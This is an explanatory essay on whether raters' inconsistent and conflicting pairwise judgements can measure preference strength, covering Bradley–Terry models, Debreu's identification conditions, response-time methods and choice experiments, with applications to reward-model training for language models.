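# Treating annotator inconsistency and disagreement as evidence of preference intensity

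## The argument from inconsistent choices to preference strength

Companies train chat assistants partly on judgements by people, called raters or annotators, about which of two answers is better. The label used in training usually records which answer won but not by how much. It leaves out preference intensity, or preference strength, which is how much better one option is than another for a given person. Raters also contradict themselves, picking one answer today and the other tomorrow. A family of theories in psychology and economics treats these reversals as evidence of preference strength, on the assumption that the closer two options are in value to someone, the more often that person's choice between them flips. If that is right, a developer could estimate the strength of a preference from how often the choice flips, without asking raters about strength.

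Suppose a rater compares the same two answers, A and B, ten times, with long enough between comparisons that she forgets her earlier verdicts. She picks A six times. With a second pair of answers, to a different question, she picks the same answer nine times out of ten. This suggests that her second preference is stronger. Her impression of an answer varies a little from day to day, depending on her attention, her mood and which sentences she happens to notice. A small change in impression is enough to reverse her verdict when two answers are worth nearly the same to her, but when one is worth much more, reversing it takes a large change, which is rarer.

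Ten occasions are a small sample. A rater with no preference, choosing as if by a fair coin toss, would pick A six or more times in about 38 per cent of such runs and nine or more times in about 1 per cent. The theories therefore use the choice probability, the chance that a person would choose one option over another if the question could be repeated many times. That probability often seems to be well short of certainty. In *Stochastic Choice Theory*, Strzalecki describes the share of reversed choices in experiments as substantial, whether the trials are minutes or days apart.

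An example in *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference* (Cavagnaro and Regenwetter, 2023) shows what repeated choices might add to a ranking. Two shoppers consider three promotions: a sure $25, a 50 per cent chance of $40, and a 10 per cent chance of $100. Both rank them in that order. On a scale of utility (a number for how good an option is to a person), the first shopper, who likes risk, values the three at 64.0, 62.1 and 45.0, so the first two are nearly equal and the third is much lower. The second shopper, who dislikes risk, values them at 2.4, 1.3 and 0.3, so the gap between the first and second is slightly larger than the gap between the second and third. If people choose an option more often the more strongly they prefer it, the first shopper will choose the $40 gamble over the $100 gamble more consistently than the sure $25 over the $40 gamble, and the second shopper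 will show the opposite pattern, so enough repeated choices would distinguish them.

### From choice frequencies to numbers

To get from "stronger" to "how much stronger", one needs a model of why choices vary. In a random utility model, a person attaches a fixed utility to each option, random noise disturbs each utility at the moment of choice, and the person takes whichever option has the higher sum. Writing u for utility and e for noise, she picks A when

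u(A) + e(A) > u(B) + e(B).

The chance of this depends on how large the gap u(A) − u(B) is compared with the usual size of the noise, which is the noise scale. The curve that turns a utility difference into a choice probability is the link function, and its shape follows from the distribution of the noise. As Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, noise that follows the standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) gives an especially tidy result. For two options, it is the Bradley–Terry model:

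P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

When the utilities are equal the probability is one half. As A pulls ahead, the probability climbs towards one along an S-shaped logistic curve. The formula also runs backwards. If the choice probability P is known, the utility difference is the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds:

u(A) − u(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

| Probability of choosing A | Odds | Utility difference u(A) − u(B) |
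|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 to 2 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

If the rater's ten answers matched her true choice probabilities, her second preference would be more than five times as strong as her first, 2.20 against 0.41. The same increase in probability adds more to the difference as the probability gets closer to 1. Going from 0.75 to 0.9 adds 1.10, while going from 0.9 to 0.99, a smaller step, adds 2.40.

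The differences in the last column are measured in units of noise. Kaufmann and colleagues' survey describes a common extension in which a "rationality coefficient" multiplies the utilities before the exponential. A high coefficient means the rater almost never errs, and a coefficient of zero means the rater chooses at random. The plain Bradley–Terry model sets the coefficient to one for every rater. If a rater's noise scale were twice the standard, a choice probability of 0.9 would correspond to a difference of 4.40.

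### Where the idea comes from

Gustav Fechner, a nineteenth-century founder of experimental psychology, studied how the size of a physical stimulus relates to the size of the sensation it produces. Judgements about sensations vary, and people asked which of two weights is heavier make more mistakes when the weights are close. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone developed a general mathematical model of this variability, with bell-shaped noise around each stimulus, and applied the approach to things that have no physical measure, such as attitudes. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a version in 1952 in which each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as the exponential of a utility gives the logistic formula above. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived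 the same ratio in 1959 from the axiom that the relative odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what other options are available.

Economists took up the idea in the same years, and Gerard Debreu worked out in 1958 which patterns of choice probabilities allow a reading in terms of utility differences. Models of this type now carry Fechner's name. In a Fechnerian model, as the term will be used here, the choice probability depends only on the difference between two utilities and rises with it. Thurstone's simplest model and Bradley–Terry are both Fechnerian, with different link functions. (Cavagnaro and Regenwetter use the word more broadly, for any model in which a stronger preference means a higher choice probability, however one measures strength.)

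*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) brought this argument into machine learning. People watched pairs of short video clips of a computer agent's behaviour and marked the better clip, and the researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward function to the answers. They compared the fitted rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. On the Elo scale, a clip preferred nine times in ten would lead the other by about 380 points, and one preferred six times in ten would lead by about 70.

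### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is a model trained on comparisons to give each response a score, which developers then use to train a language model. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on training language models, sets out the usual procedure. A rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks one, which gives a chosen response and a rejected response. The reward model itself is generally a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number, the score r, for a prompt and response together. Training adjusts the network so as to make this quantity small, on average, over the whole dataset:

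loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where σ is the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry formula. When the two responses have equal scores the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2.20 the loss is 0.11, and if it trails by 2.20 the loss is 2.30. Only the gap between the scores enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

Inconsistency matters to this procedure even if the developer never thinks about it. Suppose the dataset contains the rater's ten verdicts on the first pair, six for A and four for B, and let d be the score of A minus the score of B. The average loss is

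−0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln σ(−d),

and its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − 0.6. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(d) = 0.6, which means d = 0.41. For the second pair the best value is 2.20. A reward model with enough freedom to fit both pairs would reproduce the table above, and anyone who went on to treat its scores as amounts of quality would already have accepted the inference from flips to strength. Real datasets rarely repeat a comparison, so in practice the network has to pool the evidence from pairs that resemble one another.

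Raters often record the strength of a preference on a graded scale, say from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better", but this information often doesn't reach the reward model. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic's early work on Claude used eight grades, and that the developers there, as elsewhere, reduced the grades to a plain win or loss before training the reward model. After that reduction, intensity could show only in the pattern of wins and losses.

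The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model produces responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the language model to raise the average score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Because the average depends on the size of each change in score, a gain of 2.20 on one prompt outweighs a loss of 0.41 on each of five others.

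### Why intensity matters

A ranking would be enough if the task were only to find the best of several responses to one prompt. But a change that improves a language model on some prompts often makes it worse on others. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked 100 held-out comparisons through one run of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but it rose on 27 per cent of the prompts. Rankings alone cannot determine which of these trade-offs are worth accepting, because they don't record how much better one response is than another.

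Whitfill and Slocum give an example with two models and three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, an improvement worth 100 units of utility. The other has better style on the remaining two prompts, worth 0.2 units each. The stylish model wins two of the three comparisons, but its total utility is 99.6 units lower. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm whose data show only which response is better is guaranteed to select the best available model for every possible set of preferences. They conclude that developers should ask raters directly how strong their preferences are. The argument from inconsistency suggests that developers might be able to estimate this strength at lower cost from the frequencies of ordinary choices, even though a single choice does not reveal it.

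Uncertainty about outcomes creates the same need. Suppose one version of an assistant always gives a middling answer to some question, while another gives an excellent answer half the time and a poor one otherwise. Even if everyone agrees that excellent beats middling and middling beats poor, the choice between the two versions depends on whether the step from poor to middling is larger or smaller than the step from middling to excellent. The classic treatment is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem of 1947. If a person's preferences over gambles satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the same course, identifies this theorem as the result that developers rely on when they fit a single numerical reward. The theorem is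 relevant to language models because they draw their responses at random, so every prompt is a gamble for the user.

### Inconsistency and disagreement

The argument so far has considered one rater, but commercial datasets use many. Their labels can conflict for two reasons. The same rater may answer a comparison differently on different occasions, which is inconsistency, or different raters may answer it differently, which is disagreement. In the invented data below, four raters each judge the same two pairs on four occasions.

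| Rater | Pair 1, four occasions | Pair 2, four occasions |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, A, B, A | A, A, A, A |
| Second | A, B, A, A | A, A, A, A |
| Third | B, A, A, A | A, A, A, A |
| Fourth | A, A, A, B | B, B, B, B |
| Total for A | 12 of 16 | 12 of 16 |

A wins 75 per cent of the time on both pairs, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled labels would give both the same score difference, 1.10. On Pair 1, all four raters lean towards A, but each sometimes chooses B. On Pair 2, three raters always choose A and one always chooses B. The full table shows this contrast, but if each rater had judged each pair only on the first occasion, both pairs would show three votes for A and one for B, and the data would not distinguish them.

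Published agreement rates have the same ambiguity. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a figure from OpenAI's work on training models to follow instructions, in which raters agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. If we assume for simplicity that all the comparisons were alike, this rate would arise either if every rater had the same preference and acted on it 84 per cent of the time, or if 84 per cent of raters always chose A and the rest always chose B.

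A study can separate an annotator's inconsistency from disagreement between annotators only if it asks the same annotators the same questions again, and a few studies do. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators was moderate for similarity of form (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61) and low for similarity of meaning (0.33), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers also showed annotators some pairs again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order, and found their ratings highly stable. The ratings measured similarity, not preference, but they show that people can be consistent in their own judgements while differing a good deal from each other.

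### The premises

Inferring preference strength from inconsistent choices requires several assumptions, which defenders of the inference seldom list together. The full argument is as follows.

1. Choice probability rises with the utility difference. The further A stands above B for a rater, the more often she picks A.
2. Nothing else about the pair moves the choice probability. Two pairs with the same utility difference produce the same frequency of choice, whatever their subject, length or difficulty.
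3. The labels come from one set of utilities. Where a developer pools the labels of several raters, those raters value the responses alike.
4. The noise scale is the same across raters and over time. A choice probability of 0.9 stands for the same difference whoever the rater is, and at the end of a shift as much as at the start.
5. There is a settled preference behind the answers. The rater has a view of the two responses before the question arrives, and her varying answers are noisy reports of it.
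6. The labels are sincere. Each time, the rater marks the response that seems better to her at that moment.

The conclusion is that the more evenly the labels on a comparison are split, the weaker the preference, and that its strength can be calculated from the proportions of labels if the link function is known.

The last clause depends on the Bradley–Terry formula. Without a particular link function, the premises rank preferences by strength but do not yield figures such as 0.41 and 2.20. The third premise is needed for the argument from a crowd's disagreement, but not for the argument from a single rater's inconsistency. The following sections examine the premises in turn, beginning with the mathematics that connects choice probabilities to utility differences.

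## When choice frequencies measure utility differences

Suppose a rater could repeat every comparison without limit, forgetting her earlier answers each time, so that a researcher knew her choice probabilities exactly. Would those probabilities determine how far apart the options are in utility? This is a question of identification, that is, whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine the quantity sought. *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (Debreu, 1958) gives conditions under which a single chooser's probabilities do determine these distances, and the conditions don't specify a logistic curve or any other particular curve.

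### The quadruple condition and solvability

Write P(a, b) for the probability that the rater picks a over b. As Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, states it, the first of Debreu's conditions, the quadruple condition, concerns any four options a, b, c and d:

P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d).

Every Fechnerian model satisfies this. If choice probabilities depend only on utility differences and rise with them, the first inequality means that

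u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

Adding u(b) − u(c) to both sides gives

u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d),

which is the second inequality, written in utilities.

The condition rules out some choosers whose probabilities still rise with value. Ryan (2019), in *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice*, constructs one. Each option has a value between 0 and 1, and an option worth x is chosen over one worth y, where x ≥ y, with probability ½ + ½x²(x − y). The same gap in value therefore has a larger effect between two good options than between two poor ones. Let a, b, c and d be worth 1, 7/8, 1/2 and 0. Then P(a, b) and P(c, d) are both 0.5625. On a Fechnerian scale those two gaps would be equal, so P(a, c) would have to equal P(b, d), but they are 0.75 and 0.83. No rescaling of the values can therefore produce utilities whose differences line up with this chooser's frequencies.

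Debreu's second condition, solvability, requires that if P(a, b) ≥ π ≥ P(a, c) for some probability π strictly between 0 and 1, there is an option e for which P(a, e) = π. For example, if a is chosen over b nine times in ten and over c six times in ten, then for every frequency in between, such as seven in ten, there must be an option that a is chosen over exactly that often. Gambles for money can come close to meeting this condition, because an experimenter can vary the stakes by a cent at a time.

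Solvability is sufficient for Debreu's result but not necessary. Ryan describes a Fechnerian chooser who fails solvability because they pick the better option more than three-quarters of the time, however small its advantage, so no frequency between 0.5 and 0.75 occurs. But Dana Scott showed in 1964 that the quadruple condition is not sufficient on its own, since a set of options can satisfy it and still have no Fechnerian utilities.

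### What the theorem delivers

When both conditions hold, there is a utility function u such that P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d). Any other function with this property is u multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The researcher can choose the zero and the unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but everything else is fixed, including whether one difference is three times another.

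Researchers can build a utility scale without a formula for converting frequencies into numbers by looking for equal frequencies. For two options with P(a, b) = 0.9, the researcher sets u(b) = 0 and u(a) = 1, then searches for an option m such that P(a, m) = P(m, b). Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, call this a stochastic midpoint. Equal frequencies mean equal differences, so u(m) = ½. Further midpoints give quarters, then eighths, until the scale is as fine as the researcher wants.

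The last step is to infer the link function from the choice frequencies. If P(a, m) is 0.75, then half a unit of utility difference corresponds to a choice probability of 0.75 and a whole unit to 0.9, which fits the logistic curve. Under the normal noise distribution in Thurstone's model, P(a, m) would be 0.74. Separating these two possibilities by two standard errors would take more than six thousand repetitions of that one comparison, which suggests how far ordinary data fall short of what the theorem requires.

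### Whether the differences are strengths of preference

Even with perfect data, people dispute whether utility differences measure how much better one response is than another. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, point out that the uniqueness holds only after one has decided to represent the choices by differences. If each utility u is replaced by its exponential, the same choice probabilities depend on ratios instead. Bradley and Terry's original strengths are these exponentials. Suppose three responses have strengths 1, 9 and 81, so that each beats the one before it nine times in ten. The utilities rise by 2.20 at each step, while the strengths rise by 8 and then by 72. Both scales give the same frequencies, so the frequencies can't show which scale measures how much better one response is. Reinforcement learning averages scores, so its results would depend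 on which scale is used.

Baccelli and Mongin also object that Debreu-style conditions are only about choice probabilities, not strength of preference, so calling the resulting differences "strengths" adds something the theorem doesn't contain. They support this with a counterexample that the statistician Leonard Savage put to Luce. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, leaning slightly towards the pony. He also wavers between the pony and a better bicycle, leaning slightly towards the bicycle. But he chooses the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. If the first two probabilities are both 0.55, a logistic curve gives utility differences of 0.20 each, and he should then choose the better bicycle over the ordinary one only 60 per cent of the time. That choice is presumably so easy because the bicycles are so alike.

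Baccelli and Mongin reject the interpretation of choice frequencies as preference differences. They prefer a method that Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet proposed in 1955, in which people compare differences directly. For example, a person who owns a toaster and a floor waxer says whether she would rather trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. The logical part of their objection seems right. The theorem turns the first premise of the argument, that choice probability rises with the utility difference, into a scale, but it gives no reason to believe that the scale measures strength of preference. That would have to come from other evidence, such as experiments in which people both make choices and report how strong their preferences are.

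### Few comparisons and the choice of curve

With few options, choice frequencies alone put only weak limits on the sizes of utility differences. Davidson and Marschak show that any Fechnerian chooser satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time, then a beats c at least as often as a beats b and at least as often as b beats c. With exactly three options, this condition also guarantees that suitable utilities exist, but their values can still vary widely. Suppose P(a, b) = 0.8, P(b, c) = 0.7 and P(a, c) = 0.9, and set u(c) = 0 and u(a) = 1. Without a link function, these frequencies imply only that the gap between a and b is bigger than the gap between b and c, so u(b) could be anything between 0 and ½.

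Adding a link function narrows u(b) to a single value. The logit link, which is the logistic curve, and the probit link, which assumes normally distributed noise, both put it at about 0.38. The two curves have nearly the same shape for choice probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9, so the choice of link hardly matters there, but it matters a great deal at more extreme probabilities. The table gives the utility difference that each link assigns to a choice probability, with the difference at 0.75 as the unit. The last column uses a straight line that reaches certainty at twice that difference.

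| Choice probability | Logit | Probit | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.999 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 2.0 |

A preference with a choice probability of 0.99 is 4.2 times as strong as one with a probability of 0.75 under the logit link, 3.4 times as strong under the probit link, and twice as strong under a linear link. Choice probability rises with the utility difference under all three, and a dataset with only one or two judgments per pair can't distinguish them. The strengths that a Bradley–Terry model assigns to the strongest preferences therefore come largely from its formula.

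### Utility divided by noise

A choice probability fixes only the ratio of the utility difference to the noise scale, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. This does no harm if the noise scale is the same for every pair that one person judges, because it then simply serves as the unit of measurement. If it differs from pair to pair, the ranking of strengths can come out wrong. Suppose A is better than B by 1 with a noise scale of 1, and C is better than D by 2 with a noise scale of 4, perhaps because C and D are long and technical. Under the logit link, where the log-odds equal the difference divided by the noise scale, the rater picks A 73 per cent of the time and C only 62 per cent of the time, although the second preference is twice as strong. (Noise scales that differ between raters cause the same trouble.)

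This has affected published conclusions. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites a study of risky choices by David Buschena and David Zilberman. Their data favoured alternatives to expected utility theory when they assumed equal noise on every pair, but the alternatives did no better than expected utility when they let the noise vary.

In principle, the quadruple condition can be used to test the assumption of equal noise. This is hard to do with reward-model datasets because raters normally compare two responses to the same prompt. If a and b answer one prompt and c and d answer another, nobody asks the rater to choose between a and c, or between b and d, and it isn't clear what such a choice would mean. With a lot of work, a researcher could use midpoints to build a separate scale for each prompt. But each scale would have its own unit, so the comparisons between prompts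 that a developer needs would still depend on the assumption of equal noise.

### Saturation and small samples

Davidson and Marschak quote an old maxim of psychophysics, that equally often noticed differences are equal "unless noticed always or never". Nearly everyone prefers six cents to five every time, and $5,000 to nothing every time. Both probabilities are 1, so a Fechnerian reading would make an extra cent worth as much as $5,000. This is saturation, the range in which choices are almost always the same and frequencies no longer separate large differences from very large ones. Davidson and Marschak's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that no option in the set is always chosen over another. They suggest amending the theory to exclude such pairs, but do not work out the amendment.

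Choice probabilities can saturate below certainty. In an example from Ryan's 2015 paper, the choice probability rises linearly with the utility difference until it levels off at 0.75, as it might for a rater who answers at random half the time whenever the better response is obvious. If a, b and c have utilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.25, the chooser picks a over b 55 per cent of the time, so she can tell them apart, but she picks either one over c 75 per cent of the time. Anyone who inferred strengths from the comparisons with c alone would conclude that a and b were equally good.

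For language models, the utility gaps worth measuring can differ so much in size that no single noise scale makes both the large and the small ones easy to measure. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, correcting a dangerous medical error was worth 100 units of utility and better style was worth 0.2. With a noise scale of 1, a rater would choose the better style 55 per cent of the time, which is measurable. But she would choose the medical correction every time, and would do the same if it were worth 50 units or 1,000. With a noise scale of 20, she would choose the medical correction 99.3 per cent of the time, so that preference would become measurable. But she would choose the better style only 50.25 per cent of the time, and distinguishing that from a coin toss would take about 160,000 repetitions.

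Small samples blur the estimates well before saturation sets in. If a rater chooses A on k occasions out of n, the estimated log-odds are ln(k / (n − k)), with a standard error of approximately

√(1/k + 1/(n − k)).

If a rater chooses A 18 times out of 20, the log-odds are 2.20 and the standard error is 0.75. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.7 to 3.7, so the strongest preference in that range is about five times the weakest. Most of the error comes from the smaller count, because the variance is 1/18 + 1/2. If one of the other two choices had gone to A, the estimate would have been 2.94, and if both had, it would have been infinite. A rater who chooses A with probability 0.9 will choose it all twenty times in about 12 per cent of such runs.

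Stronger preferences also take more repetitions to measure precisely. A standard error of 0.2 requires about 100 repetitions at a choice probability of 0.6, about 280 at 0.9 and about 2,500 at 0.99. For an isolated pair with a single label, the usual case in commercial datasets, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. In practice, similarities between pairs and the developer's decision about when to stop training keep the gap finite. Its size therefore partly reflects how the developer trained the network, as well as how the rater feels.

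### When frequencies do not reveal even the direction

So far the noise has been symmetric, so the option a person chooses more often also has the higher utility. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that without some assumption about noise, choice frequencies cannot show even which option has the higher utility, and that specialists have long known this but rarely say so. The final version of the article, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2021, starts from this impossibility.

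Suppose a rater finds answer A better than B by 1 unit on six days in ten. On the other four days she notices a serious flaw in A, and B seems better by 4 units. She picks A 60 per cent of the time, but the average difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1, so B has the higher utility. The noise averages zero, as random utility models require, but it is skewed, with many small fluctuations in A's favour and fewer large ones in B's. With suitably skewed noise, any choice frequency strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with either answer having the higher utility.

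Skewness of this kind can arise naturally. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues consider a person choosing between a sure payment of 1 and a 5 per cent chance of 20, whose attitude to risk varies from one moment to the next. They calculate that she takes the sure payment 60 per cent of the time, even though her utility for the gamble is higher by 0.05 on average. The gamble's utility is at most 0.83 below that of the sure payment when she prefers the sure payment, but can be as much as 2.31 above it when she prefers the gamble.

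Preference could be defined by the median utility difference instead of the mean, so that the option a person usually prefers counts as the one she prefers. Choice frequencies would then give the right direction, but a developer who wants to add up gains and losses needs averages. In the example, always showing A would leave the rater worse off by 1 unit a day on average.

### What response times add

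Alós-Ferrer and colleagues address this problem by recording how long each choice takes. They rely on a finding documented by psychologists since at least the 1930s: people decide faster when the options are further apart. In their model, a choice is faster when the person perceives a larger difference on that occasion, noise included, whichever option the difference favors. The researcher needs to know only the direction of this relationship, not its exact form.

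Suppose a person chooses x over y with probability p. Let Fx(t) be the share of her x choices that she makes within t seconds, and Fy(t) the same for her y choices. The theorem says that x has at least as high a utility as y if, for every t,

Fy(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × Fx(t).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives (1 − p)Fy(t) ≤ pFx(t). This means that by any time t, x must have been chosen at least as often as y.

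In the proof, each response time t corresponds to a size of perceived difference, v. The person chooses x within t seconds exactly when x seems better by at least v, and likewise for y. If the person chooses x at least as often as y within every time limit t, then for every v, differences of at least v in favour of x are at least as common as those in favour of y. The average difference therefore can't favour y. In the skewed example, large differences in favour of B were common enough to make the average favour B, but they would also have produced many very fast choices of B.

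The table applies the test to two invented raters who each pick A 60 times in 100. The first, from the skewed example, takes eight seconds over her small differences and two over her large ones.

| Deadline | First rater: A, B | Second rater: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0, 40 | 15, 14 |
| 5 seconds | 0, 40 | 39, 30 |
| 10 seconds | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |

For the first rater, B leads early and A leads late, so the test is inconclusive, whereas a simple majority count would have given the wrong answer. For the second rater, A leads throughout (assuming it also leads at the deadlines not shown), so the test shows that A has the higher utility. This holds even though her B choices are somewhat faster, with 35 per cent of them made within three seconds, compared with 25 per cent of her A choices. The larger the majority for A, the faster the B choices can be without changing the result.

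The test is cautious, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that it always recovers the right direction, given enough data, if the noise is in fact symmetric, as in the logit and probit models. Their proof also allows for additional random variation in response times, provided that this variation is independent of the variation in utility and that utility differences of every size can occur.

If the researcher assumes symmetric noise from the start, choice frequencies alone are enough to identify the preferred option, and response times can rank preferences by strength. Suppose a person chooses x over y with probability p, where x is the more frequent choice, and let d be the true utility difference between them. The measure of strength is the response time at the (1 − p)/p percentile of x choices. By symmetry, a perceived difference below 0 is exactly as likely as one above 2d. The person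 chooses y when the perceived difference is below 0, so both events have probability 1 − p. The fastest x choices that together make up a share 1 − p of all trials are therefore those with a perceived difference above 2d, and the slowest of them takes the time that corresponds to 2d. A shorter time means a larger d.

This works even when the noise differs between pairs. In the earlier example, A beat B 73 per cent of the time with a true difference of 1, and C beat D only 62 per cent of the time with a true difference of 2. Suppose this rater's response time is eight seconds divided by the perceived difference. The relevant percentile is the 37th for A's times, which is four seconds, and the 61st for C's, which is two seconds. The shorter time for C correctly indicates the stronger preference, whereas the choice frequencies gave the reverse order.

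The Fechnerian assumption, that the noise has the same shape and scale for every pair, is stronger still. Under it, choice frequencies alone can rank two options that the person has never compared. If x beats z more often than y beats z, then x has the higher utility. With response times, we can also predict how often x would beat y. If x and y both usually beat z, we start with the time by which half of all the trials between y and z have ended in a choice of y. This time corresponds to the true difference between y and z, since the perceived difference exceeds its average half the time. The predicted probability that x beats y is then the share of all trials between x and z that end in a choice of x within that time. The calculation doesn't assume a logistic or bell-shaped curve. In the published article, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer report "remarkable prediction accuracy" from applying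 these tools.

For people who rate chatbot answers, the test of direction is probably more robust than the measures of strength, because it compares response times within a single pair, where the amount of text to read is always the same. Ranking strengths across pairs assumes that a given perceived difference produces the same response time whatever the pair. That assumption fails if a rater needs four minutes to read two long answers and twenty seconds to read two short ones, unless the researcher can separate reading time from decision time.

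## Experiments on whether people are more consistent when preferences are stronger

If the argument's first premise is right, a rater will flip less often when she finds one answer much better than the other. Early evidence comes from gambling experiments that Mosteller and Nogee ran in 1951. *Beyond choice* (Butler, Isoni and colleagues, 2013) reproduces one participant's results. He was offered a bet with a two-thirds chance of winning a prize and a one-third chance of losing five cents. Mosteller and Nogee varied the prize from 7 to 16 cents and offered each version 14 times. He never took the bet at 7 cents and always took it at 16. In between, he accepted more often as the prize rose, and they estimated that he would accept half the time at 10.6 cents.

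The curve rises gradually, as the premise predicts, but it plots choices against cents, and the premise is about utility. Cents and utility are not interchangeable, since even the 7-cent bet would have gained this man 3 cents on average, and he refused it all 14 times. To plot choices against utility, Mosteller and Nogee first needed a utility scale, and they built one from the same choices by treating a bet that a person accepted half the time as equal in utility to refusing. They acknowledged that a utility difference of zero therefore had to correspond to a choice frequency of 50 per cent. They also chose which participants' curves to print.

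### When a fitted curve looks like evidence

Researchers now usually estimate utilities by fitting a random utility model, which makes the circularity harder to see. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, point out that these models assume from the start that people err less when utilities are further apart. Researchers fit the utilities that make a person's choices most probable under that assumption. If they then plot the same choices against the fitted utilities, errors will seem to become less frequent as the difference in utility grows, whether or not the person chose that way.

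Two members of that team had demonstrated the problem in 2022 with a simulation. They created 93 imaginary people, each of whom accepted or refused 170 bets at the toss of a fair coin, so nothing about the bets affected the answers. They then fitted a utility function to each person's answers and plotted the frequency of betting against the fitted utility difference. The plot showed a smooth S-shaped curve, as a logit or probit model would predict. The curve appeared because some imaginary people accepted more long shots than others by chance, so their fitted utility functions showed a taste for risk. Those functions gave long shots a high utility, which made the accepted bets cluster on the right of the plot.

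The two economists fitted the utilities to half of the answers and plotted the other half. The curve disappeared, because a chance run of long shots in one half does not carry over to the other.

### Bets on playing cards

The same two economists applied this split to real choices. They recruited 96 students, excluded three who could not understand the task, and offered the other 93 a series of 170 bets. For each bet, the student saw a red card, two black cards from a deck numbered 1 to 10, and a prize. A bet cost 10 cents and won the prize if the next black card was higher than the red one. Suppose the red card was an 8 and the black cards were a 2 and a 4. Of the eight black cards left, only the 9 and the 10 would win, so the chance of winning was one in four and the break-even prize was 40 cents. Prizes ranged from 50 per cent below the break-even amount to 50 per cent above it.

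The economists estimated each student's attitude to risk from the odd-numbered bets and used it to calculate utilities for the even-numbered ones, then did the reverse. On average, 27 per cent of a student's choices were errors, meaning that they went against the utilities estimated from the other half. As the premise predicts, about half the choices were errors when betting and passing had nearly the same utility, and the rate fell gradually to almost zero at the largest differences. A 1 per cent increase in the utility difference raised the probability of a correct choice by 0.18 per cent on average. Differences in expected winnings predicted correct choices less well. The corresponding figure was 0.12 per cent, and the probability rose unevenly. The distance between the numbers on the cards had no clear effect on choices.

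This is good evidence that consistency increases with the utility difference, because the held-out choices could have shown no pattern, as they did in the simulation. The results also held up under other utility functions and other assumptions about noise. They are weaker evidence for the exact shape of the link function, because eighty-five choices give only a rough estimate of someone's attitude to risk. Some of the 27 per cent must therefore be errors in the estimates rather than in the students' choices, and these errors make the curve look flatter than it is.

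Experimenters can also avoid the circularity by setting the values themselves. *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths* (Duffy and Smith, 2023) analyses the choices of 119 people who each picked one of two lines on a screen 120 times, and who were paid more for picking longer lines. The lines differed by 1 to 40 pixels (half a millimetre to nearly two centimetres). Each extra pixel of difference raised the chance of picking the longer line by about 2.3 percentage points on average. Of 56 sets of three lines, 54 satisfied strong stochastic transitivity, the condition that every Fechnerian chooser meets. The logistic curve also fitted the choices better than the probit curve in most versions of the analysis.

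Doubling the money at stake did not make people pick the longer line more often, which fits the premise less well. Half of the trials paid up to $20 and the other half up to $10, with the same pairs of lines in both. People took longer and looked at the lines more often in the higher-paying trials, but their choices were no more accurate. In this experiment, consistency depended on how easily people could see the difference in length, not on how much that difference was worth to them.

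### Choosing at random on purpose

Agranov and Ortoleva argued in 2017 that people often vary their choices deliberately, whereas the discussion so far has treated flips as accidents. The idea goes back to Machina's 1985 theory, in which a person may prefer a mixture of two gambles to either gamble alone. If nobody offers her the mixture, she can produce it by choosing one gamble on some occasions and the other on the rest. A rater who did this would pick answer A six times in ten because she wanted that mixture, and that rate would not measure the size of her preference relative to random noise.

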